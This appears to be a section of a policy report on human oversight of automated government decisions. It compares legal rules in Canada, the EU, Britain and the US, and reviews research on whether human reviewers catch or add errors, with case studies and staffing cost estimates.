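The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision at the two higher impact levels. At those levels, departments must also build specific points for human intervention into the process. The final-decision rule is weakest where software prepares the file, because the official who decides may never see what the software left out. An earlier intervention point could fix that, but departments choose where to put them.

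Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

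The word "solely" gives organizations a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer improves nothing. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on London local government, describes the same double role in British law, where human review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated" and is also a safeguard. European regulators therefore insist that the review be meaningful. According to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance*, the reviewer must consider factors besides the automated recommendation. Under the Dutch regulator's guidance, as summarized in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), reviewers should also look beyond the algorithm's inputs.

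In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed another loophole by ruling that a German credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 if lenders drew strongly on it. The ruling resembles OMB's "principal basis" test, but it makes the company that produces the score responsible as well as the lender that uses it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, still finds that neither law deals adequately with the quality of human involvement.

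Britain inherited Article 22 but has replaced it with the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since February 5, 2026, the Act has allowed most significant decisions to be made without meaningful human involvement. The organization must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". People who ask for human involvement now get it after the decision. This helps those who know a decision is wrong and want to object, but it does much less for accuracy, since people who don't notice an error won't ask anyone to fix it.

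A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, including health records. In Britain, an agency could decide the worker's disability claim automatically only with the worker's explicit consent, or if a law required or authorized the decision and there was a substantial public interest. The rule applies to approvals as well as refusals.

The British act sets lower standards for police and intelligence work. Police can withhold the usual safeguards to protect an investigation, for example, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. That may catch errors, but the suspect gets no chance to speak. For the intelligence services, the act requires only that someone had an opportunity to influence the decision, even if nobody used it. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement outside the intelligence services.

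Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers biometric identification, which means identifying people from their face or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule is meant to catch errors, which researchers have found facial recognition makes more often with Black women than with White men. However, EU or national law can drop the check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in those areas can lead to someone's arrest. The rule is due to take effect in December 2027, along with the others for such systems. M-25-21 has no two-person rule for tools like the face-matching app that US immigration agents use.

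### Force, and the June 2026 memorandum

The US military's rule on autonomous weapons is less strict than people often assume. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or contain the phrase "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained about the earlier version. Most proposals for such weapons must go through a demanding review by senior officials. A commander might therefore exercise judgment by choosing the area and time limit for an attack, and the weapon might then select its own targets.

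The January 2023 version of the directive also kept the requirement that people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war (Garamone 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Allies use similarly flexible wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply".

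On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline passed on September 3, so the 2023 wording may be out of date already or soon. The memo doesn't reserve any decision for a person. It keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting privacy and civil liberties. It also requires systems to be "controllable", and its definition of that term, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, describes a human on the loop.

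The memo also rescinded President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". The rescinded guidance appears to include a framework that barred agencies from letting AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status and from removing the human in the loop from actions critical to the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. Congress separately endorsed the nuclear principle in the defense authorization act for 2025, so that principle survives as a statement of policy. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy advocacy group EPIC complains that the new memo tells agencies little about how to protect rights. New rules for national security systems may fill part of the gap, since the memo calls for as much consistency with M-25-21 as is appropriate.

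Suppliers are now less likely to impose their own limits. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The June memo orders agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on.

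### Automatic approvals, human refusals

Another way to divide the work is to let the system grant requests but allow only a person to refuse them. The idea is that a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful approval, and that people who get what they asked for don't need a hearing. Parts of existing law already reflect this. At the higher impact levels, Canada's directive requires departments to explain individual denials to the people affected. The British rules for police apply only to automated decisions with adverse effects.

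Canada's immigration department uses a version of the rule for visitor visas. Since 2018, software has sorted some applications by complexity, at first only online applications from China and India, and since 2022 all visitor visa applications from outside the country. For the most routine ones, the software can find that the applicant meets the eligibility requirements. An officer still checks for reasons to keep the person out, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. Officers assess all the other applications themselves, and the software can't refuse anyone. The software therefore approves only one part of the application, which is less than the asymmetric rule would allow. The department also chose to be stricter than the directive requires, since it rated the system at Level II, where the directive would permit fully automated decisions.

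The rule can harm even applicants whom the software doesn't reject. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 600 of them qualify. The software approves 400, including 8 who don't qualify. Officers review the other 600, of whom only 208 qualify, so the share of qualified applicants in their pool falls from 60% to about 35%. If officers treat the lack of software approval as a warning, some of the 208 won't get visas they would have received before.

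A similar worry arose in Britain, where the Home Office used a tool to sort visa applications. The department defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", according to *When Is a Decision Automated*. Campaigners challenged it in court because its ratings relied partly on nationality. In August 2020, before the court heard the case, the Home Office promised to stop using it. Canada's software could raise the same problem without any rule about nationality, because officers' past decisions helped shape it. If officers approved some groups more readily, the software may also send members of those groups to the fast queue more often.

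Automatic approvals don't have to lengthen the wait for human review. If an officer needs 20 minutes for each application, automatic approvals in this example save 133 hours, which officers could spend on the remaining 600 people. If the department cuts staff instead, the difficult cases wait as long as before while the easy ones go through in days. An agency that adopts the asymmetric rule should therefore publish waiting times for both queues.

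Wrongful approvals also do harm. Applicants can learn which answers lead to quick approval, and fraudsters can repeat those answers thousands of times. In benefit programs, even an honest recipient can suffer, because the government may later demand the money back. Other people can be harmed when an agency wrongly approves a gun permit or an unsafe medical device. In those areas, the agency should have a person make the approvals, either in addition to the refusals or instead of them.

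The rule also fails when places are limited. If an agency has one job and 900 applicants, an automatic approval for one applicant takes a chance away from the others. The rule works best for programs like visitor visas and disability benefits, where everyone who qualifies can be approved.

### The case against a person in every decision

Officials often disagree with each other. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) compared how often different examiners approved disability claims, and estimated that for about 23% of applicants, the result depended on which examiner received the file. If that share still holds, chance affects the first decision for about 500,000 of the 2.2 million people who apply each year. Software that treated identical files identically would remove that element of chance, but a person with the power to change its results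 could bring it back.

Delay also does serious harm. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability appeal. Many would have died anyway, and some of the wait comes from collecting medical records. But when officials spend time confirming obvious approvals, other claimants wait longer.

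In some situations, a person can't act fast enough. A footnote in M-25-21 gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and can't practicably wait for human approval. If a thief has taken over a claimant's account and is redirecting the monthly payment, software should lock the account at once, and a person can then check whether the lock was justified. This protects the claimant better than waiting an hour for someone to approve the lock.

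A person's presence doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Ramos had elite soldiers, air support and several sources that agreed, and still fired at the wrong place. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the data might have changed the outcome, but still wants people to make the final decision in close combat. Michigan used software that accused people of unemployment fraud. According to Crootof and her coauthors, an audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the reviewers helped.

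These objections are strong against requiring a person in every decision for the sake of accuracy, but weaker when the goal is something else. Software that decides identical cases the same way can repeat a mistake in all of them, and a claimant who was wrongly refused will still want someone to listen. Faster processing doesn't give an agency legal authority that Congress gave to somebody else. The objections suggest that agencies should use people at fewer points and give them more time there, except where the law or the need for discretion requires a person in each case.

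### The disability claim, stage by stage

**Asking about eligibility.** America.gov has only the information the warehouse worker types in. The worker may write "I can do light work" without realizing that brief effort at home is different from working a full week. The site should be allowed to encourage people to apply, but it should never discourage them without offering a person to talk to. Staff should also read a random sample of conversations with people who decided not to apply, because appeal statistics will not include them.

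The scoring model moves likely approvals forward in the queue. An official doesn't need to approve each change in the order, but should answer for how long people with low scores wait. Staff can sample low-scoring claims to find those that should have moved faster, and should let claimants ask for priority if their illness suddenly worsens.

**Preparing the medical file.** The main risk at this stage is a missing document. The examiner needs access to the complete original records and enough time to call a clinic about a gap. Random checks can show whether the tool regularly misses certain kinds of evidence, such as scans or handwritten notes. Hearings can't be relied on to catch missing documents, because most people don't appeal and those who do may not know which document the examiner missed.

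**The first decision.** All the reasons except the hearing, which comes later, apply directly here. The law requires a physician's review whether the claim is approved or denied, so the agency can't let software approve claims on its own. Congress would have to change that law before the agency could adopt the full asymmetric rule. The examiner also judges how far pain or fatigue limits the worker, and is accountable for the result. Software could still recommend quick approvals, which would give the physician and the examiner more time for difficult claims.

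**Reconsideration.** If the worker objects, an examiner who did not take part in the first decision reviews the claim. The second review adds little if both examiners use the same tool and it leaves out the same heart scan both times. The second examiner should start from the original records and talk to the worker, or at least look for facts the first examiner didn't have.

At the hearing, the worker can tell an administrative law judge what a normal day is like, and the judge can ask questions that no one thought of before. Software can organize the evidence for the judge. But if it also drafts a denial before the hearing, the worker may be arguing against a result that already exists. The judge should decide first and then use software to draft the reasons or look for contradictions, which is closer to what the Insight program does today.

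**Stopping payments.** Suppose the worker wins and the agency reviews the case three years later. Software could safely continue the payments if nothing has changed, with random checks to catch people who have recovered. Only a person should stop payments, after asking the worker for new evidence. A worker who appeals quickly can ask to keep receiving benefits during the appeal, but may have to repay them if it fails. The agency should explain that risk before the worker chooses.

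## Does human review catch the machine's errors?

A reviewer can correct a wrong recommendation only if they notice the error and have enough time and authority to change it. Governments have usually assumed that reviewers will catch and correct errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared that assumption with the published research and found that people did this poorly in most studies.

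### Forty-one policies and two flaws

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They were 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about disputed risk scores used in American criminal courts and by the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

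Green sorted the documents by the role they give the reviewer. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, many modeled on the GDPR's Article 22. Fourteen, including Canada's directive and all ten documents on risk scores, stress the official's discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green first argues that research doesn't support any of these approaches. A ban on solely automated decisions changes nothing in courts or child welfare offices, where a person already makes the final decision, and elsewhere a token reviewer is enough to get around it. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and Green cites a study of live facial recognition in which London police believed the computer's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges often override risk scores, but in several places they mostly did so to detain people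 the tool would have released. They were also often harsher toward Black defendants than toward White defendants with the same score.

None of the seven policies on meaningful human input defines it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green responds that judges can already disagree with the system, that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

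The second criticism is that promising human review makes a bad tool easier to adopt and gives its owners someone to blame, even if the reviewer catches nothing. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators, and the companies behind the system blamed its operators too. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, then reassured critics that it was only a "second opinion" for staff to review. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of reassurance to greenwashing, because the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without describing what the human does.

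Green also finds a contradiction in some courts' reasoning. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that changes no sentences is useless, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some. OPM's hiring memo contains a similar condition, that the official would have reached the same result from the source documents alone. The objection is weaker there, since a tool that finds the right page of a résumé can save time without changing the outcome.

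Green criticizes relying on reviewers to check outputs for mistakes, not the other reasons for keeping a person in a decision. Green doesn't want full automation, and proposes that agencies be required to show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt a tool.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Whether a reviewer improves decisions depends on two rates. The *catch rate* is the share of the software's errors that the reviewer corrects. The *false override rate* is the share of the software's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If the software's error rate is e, the catch rate is c and the false override rate is f, then

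final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

The errors that remain after human review are those the reviewer misses and those the reviewer creates. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but wrongly changes a share f of the correct outputs. Review reduces errors only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × f.

Suppose a reviewer fixes half of the software's errors and spoils 3% of its correct outputs. If the software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer fixes 50 and spoils 27, so wrong decisions fall from 100 to 77. If a better version gets only 20 cases wrong, the same reviewer fixes 10 and spoils about 29, so wrong decisions rise from 20 to about 39. They rise because the better version leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil.

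This helps to explain the results of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. It covers 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the pairs did worse on tasks that required a decision and better on tasks that required people to create something. They also tended to gain when the person was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better than the person.

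The meta-analysis measures the loss against the better partner, so the last finding doesn't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. If an examiner is right 70% of the time, the software 90% and the pair 85%, the pair does five percentage points worse than the software alone but 15 points better than the examiner alone. Whether the agency should count this as a success depends on whether it could legally have let the software decide.

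### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

Agencies rarely find out how their staff handle a model's errors, because they rarely know which outputs were wrong. Allegheny County is an exception. When its child welfare hotline receives a report of possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to investigate. In August 2016 the county began to show screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

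The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including the period before the tool was introduced.

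The screeners used the tool, investigating 71% of the highest-risk cases after it arrived, up from 58% before, while the overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they didn't follow it blindly. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases where the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of those where the score shown was correct or too high. Their suspicions were usually justified, since social workers opened a case after visiting more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

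Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. At the top, they closed 43% of the cases that the tool had wrongly flagged for mandatory investigation, but they closed 34% of all flagged cases, so they must have overridden many correct flags too. Some of those overrides were surely reasonable, since the score covers only part of what a screener should consider. A likely reason screeners had more trouble with inflated scores is that a caller's story can reveal a danger missing from the records, while very little in a phone call can prove that a family is safer than its score suggests.

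De-Arteaga and colleagues think three conditions helped. Screeners could still open the original records, where the figures were correct. They had learned to judge cases before there was a score. And the tool gave them only a number, without an explanation that might have persuaded them not to look further. The researchers studied past decisions and couldn't change one condition at a time, so they can't say which mattered most. The second condition also weakens over time, because people hired after an agency adopts the tool never practice without it, so good early results might not last.

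### Bail hearings in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, overriding a risk-assessment tool's bail recommendation was often the better choice. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The judges "are not required to follow" it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

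Researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge would see the assessment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed interim data from 1,891 hearings, about half of them with the assessment. Judges' decisions matched its recommendation in 70% of cases when they didn't see it and in about 75% when they did. The share of people who had to post cash bail was almost the same, at 25.2% without the assessment and 25.6% with it.

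It's harder to tell whether the decisions got better. A judge makes a mistake by releasing someone who then misses court, or by requiring bail from someone who would have come back without it. We can't observe the second kind of mistake, because nobody knows what the person would have done if released without conditions. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Randomization makes it possible to compare judges' mistakes with and without the assessment, even though no one knows how many of the people they didn't release would have returned to court. Suppose there are 1,000 hearings in each group. Without the assessment, judges release 750 people, of whom 600 return to court and 150 don't. With it, they also release 750, of whom 610 return and 140 don't. Let G be the number of people in each group who would return if released. G is unknown, but it should be about the same in both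 groups because hearings were assigned at random. The number of unnecessary bail orders is then G − 600 without the assessment and G − 610 with it. G cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so judges with the assessment made 10 fewer unnecessary bail orders. They also made 10 fewer wrong releases, for a total of 20 fewer mistakes.

With the real data, seeing the assessment didn't significantly improve the judges' decisions, and the difference was close to zero. The researchers also estimated a range for how the tool would have performed alone, and it did worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. It mostly erred by recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. The researchers also tried a large language model in the judge's place, and it did worse too, though models have improved a great deal since then.

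Judges overrode the tool in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, and an agency that pushed them to comply would probably have increased the number of errors. An auditor might have taken the overrides as a sign that judges were resisting good advice, but a high override rate isn't evidence of that until someone has checked whether the judges or the tool were right.

Later research on courts is mostly consistent with the small effect in Dane County. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied Travis County, Texas, which introduced risk scores overnight. Releases without a cash payment rose by 6.5% and detention before trial fell by 8.5%, but both changes disappeared within two months. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on pretrial and sentencing decisions and concluded that AI aids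 have had at most modest effects.

### Advice that discriminates

Lawmakers also expect reviewers to stop discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

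About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who chose without AI slightly favored women and Germans. Those with the fair AI favored neither gender but still favored Germans. Those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team that summarized the results, warned that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination.

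Yet the professionals didn't rely on the AI much. When it clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. Even so, the AI's slight influence was enough to pass on its bias and turn the group's small preference for women into one for men. An audit of individual decisions could easily miss this, since each professional would seem to be exercising independent judgment.

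In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, personal preferences affected participants' choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. These statistics support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that people followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

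Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whom Gaudeul and colleagues cite, found stronger evidence of selective trust. In their experiments in the Netherlands, participants assessed teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted the other evidence. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm followed it no more than those who believed it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively, whichever source they believed it came from.

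The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find the selective pattern. They suggest that a recent scandal over false fraud accusations against Dutch parents, many of them from immigrant families, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade, and officials in countries without such a scandal may lack it.

### Why some reviewers defer and others don't

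These studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people trust software more than a human expert. A reviewer who accepts bad advice equally often from both shows no automation bias on that test but still lets errors through. For an agency, how often reviewers catch errors matters more than whether they would have made the same mistakes with a human adviser.

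The reviewers also had different information. A hotline screener has heard the caller and can open the family's records, so a wrong score may contradict something the screener already knows. A police officer who gets a face match sees two photographs that the software paired because they look alike. The photographs contain no sign that the match is wrong, and the officer may well find the two people as hard to tell apart as the software did. The examiner in the disability case could be in either position, depending on whether they open the original records.

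De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis from prediction. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where someone could find the correct answer now, such as a fault in an aircraft or a disease in a patient. They have mostly found the opposite, *algorithm aversion*, in predictions of what someone will do, such as whether a student will do well. No one can predict behavior without errors, and people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often abandon it, even when their own predictions are worse. A disability decision involves both diagnosis and prediction, since the examiner has to establish what the heart scan shows and then estimate whether the worker will be able to work in the coming year.

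People tend to defer to a machine more when the task is complex or time is short, and less when they know they will have to answer publicly for the result. Judges sign their own orders and often face voters, so they have more reason to resist a score than a clerk with a long queue. Reviewers also give advice more weight when it confirms what they already believe, as when it matched stereotypes about the teachers.

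Because these explanations come from comparing different studies, they can't show how much each feature matters. Hotline screeners differ from London police officers in training, workload, information and the consequences of a mistake. An agency can still use the explanations to guess which kind of error its staff are likely to make. It should expect reviewers to accept wrong outputs if they have no separate information and handle many cases an hour, and to reject correct ones if they are predicting behavior and have seen the tool fail.

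### When checking means redoing the work

Most reviewers in these studies saw a score, a grade or a recommendation, whereas officials who use general-purpose AI have to check pages of text. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use the example of British policing to argue that human review of such text often makes no sense.

The argument starts with older, narrow tools. A risk model produces a number, and the officer adds information the model lacked and decides what to do. The officer doesn't have to repeat the calculation, so the two do different jobs. A general-purpose model that summarizes a case file or assesses a witness statement is doing the officer's own job. To find an error in the summary, the officer must know what a correct one would contain. An officer who already knows that doesn't need the summary, and any other officer has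 to read the file, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Agencies therefore can't have both the time savings and the careful review they are promising.

Fluent text makes the reviewer's job even harder. Relins and Birks cite an experiment with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiment measured persuasion, not how often an official would miss an error in a draft. Relins and Birks also cite evidence that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, so an officer who finds the reasons convincing may have learned little about whether the conclusion is right.

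The argument is strong for some kinds of text and much weaker for others. Suppose an AI summary of the warehouse worker's 1,000-page file makes 40 factual statements and cites a page for each. At a minute per statement, the examiner can check them all in 40 minutes. Reading the whole file at two pages a minute would take more than eight hours. Checking the citations will catch an invented test result or a misread date, in a small fraction of the time needed to write the summary by hand.

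Checking each statement in a summary against the file won't reveal that the summary left out a heart scan on page 730. A reviewer can confirm that something is in the file by finding one page, but has to check the whole file to confirm that nothing else in it matters. Relins and Birks note that every sentence in a text can be accurate while the whole is misleading.

A drafted denial of disability benefits usually takes longer to check than a drafted approval. A single test result that clearly meets the agency's medical criteria may be almost enough to confirm that a claim deserves approval. A denial usually rests on a lack of sufficient evidence, so the reviewer has much more to read. An agency that gives reviewers 20 minutes for either kind of draft will catch a larger share of its wrongful approvals than of its wrongful denials.

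Relins and Birks also overlook the officials who already know the answer. If an examiner has read the file and decided the claim, an AI can draft the letter that explains the decision, and the examiner will quickly see whether the draft is right. The draft is still useful, because writing a clear letter takes time even for someone who knows what it should say. But an examiner who reads the draft before the file is in the position that Relins and Birks describe.

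A program can easily check parts of other outputs, such as whether the sums in a payment notice add up or whether a letter includes the deadline for an appeal. But these checks cover only what someone thought to specify. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which computer code that passed its automated tests was often still unfit for use.

Agencies can combine savings with careful review when an official can confirm a statement by looking in one place, or has made a decision before seeing the draft, so the claim that they can't is too broad. This doesn't work when the danger is an omission or a slanted emphasis, as it is in many of the summaries agencies want most. Relins and Birks add that a summary may count as routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to protect someone, so the agency may not know in advance which omissions will do harm.

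### Where review breaks down

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these failures by more than reviewers' inattention, starting with what the reviewer is able to do.

They borrow the idea of an *oracle machine* from the theory of computation. This is an algorithm that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their version the outside source is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results, and the power to stop the machine doesn't count. This gives three kinds of setup:

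- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only let it run or stop it. An example is a supervisor with a stop button for a payment program.
- In an *endpoint action*, the machine asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the result. An examiner who makes the final decision on a claim is in this position.
- In an *involved interaction*, the machine asks several real questions, perhaps without any fixed limit. An examiner might tell an assistant which illnesses to look for, read what it finds and then redirect the search.

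Chiodo and colleagues argue that each setup tends to fail in its own way. People who only monitor the machine get tired, trust it too much or lack the courage to stop it. An endpoint action works only if the final screen shows the person enough to judge. An involved interaction gives the person the most influence, but it's more complicated, and many small exchanges can look like scrutiny without changing the result. It's also harder to work out afterward who caused an error.

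The researchers then sort the failures into five categories. The examples in the last column come from the cases discussed so far.

| Where review fails | Typical causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Unexpected inputs, biased or wrong outputs | Database queries in Allegheny County that returned zeros |
| The workflow | Too little time, power or support; late warnings | An official who has to sign 200 recommendations a day |
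| The interface | Confusing or incomplete outputs, poor training | A file summary that omits the heart scan |
| The person | Automation bias, other biases, fatigue, lack of courage | London police who believed too many face matches |
| Outside pressure | Unreasonable laws, social expectations or workplace demands | Recruiters who put the company's interests above their own view of fairness |

The categories come from the researchers' consultations with startups between 2020 and 2022 and from earlier literature. An agency can use them as a checklist, but they can't show how common each failure is. Real failures tend to fall into several categories, as the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car did.

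In March 2018, an Uber test car hit a woman in Arizona while driving itself with an employee at the wheel. The employee was supposed to keep hands and feet hovering over the controls without touching them, since a touch would turn off the self-driving mode. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without prompting the employee to do anything. Its sensors detected the woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software had no category for someone crossing outside a crosswalk. For about four seconds, it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but warned the employee only in the last 0.2 seconds, about as long as a person takes to react. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a video on a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

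The employee was inattentive, but even an attentive one could not have acted on that warning. Chiodo and colleagues find failures in the software, the workflow, the interface and the employee, as well as a poor safety culture at the company. Yet the law held only the employee responsible.

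## What does effective human review need, and what does it cost?

Human review reduces errors only if reviewers fix more outputs than they spoil, and the difference can be small. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 4% of them wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors but spoil 2% of the correct outputs. They fix 20 of the 40 errors and add about 19 new ones, so the agency pays for 1,000 reviews and ends up with about 39 wrong decisions instead of 40.

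These rates are illustrative, and small changes in them matter a lot:

| Software's error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 2% | 40 | 39 |
| 4% | 20% | 2% | 40 | 51 |
| 4% | 80% | 2% | 40 | 27 |
| 4% | 50% | 0.5% | 40 | 25 |
| 4% | 80% | 0.5% | 40 | 13 |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 10 | 25 |
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 100 | 68 |

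When software is right 96% of the time, reviewers see 24 correct outputs for every wrong one. At that accuracy, reducing the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change from 2% to 0.5% prevents slightly more errors than raising the share of wrong outputs they catch from 50% to 80%. Most proposals for better oversight concentrate on the errors that reviewers miss. An agency that adopts them should check that its reviewers haven't also started changing more correct outputs.

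### The staffing bill

Reviewing 1,000 cases a day at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, or about 24 reviewers working seven hours each. At 30 seconds each, it takes a little over eight hours, barely more than one reviewer's day. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) assumes that an hour of a benefit reviewer's time costs $40, including wages and benefits. The ten-minute review then costs about $6,700 a day. With the rates in the table's first row, it prevents less than one error a day. If reviewers caught 80% of errors and made only 0.5% of correct outputs wrong, it would prevent 27, at about $245 each.

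Social Security's 2.2 million disability claims a year average about 8,800 per working day. Checking each for ten minutes would take about 210 reviewers, but ten minutes isn't enough to look for a missing scan in a 1,000-page file.

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, warns that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the efficiency agencies hope to gain. It says staff numbers and review time should grow with the number of algorithmic decisions, and that agencies without enough people for long-term oversight should be "extremely cautious" about adopting AI at all. If reviewers fall behind and applicants have to wait, the report says, the agency should consider presuming that applicants qualify. Social Security couldn't do that with disability claims, because the law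 requires a physician's review even for approvals.

### Time and authority to disagree

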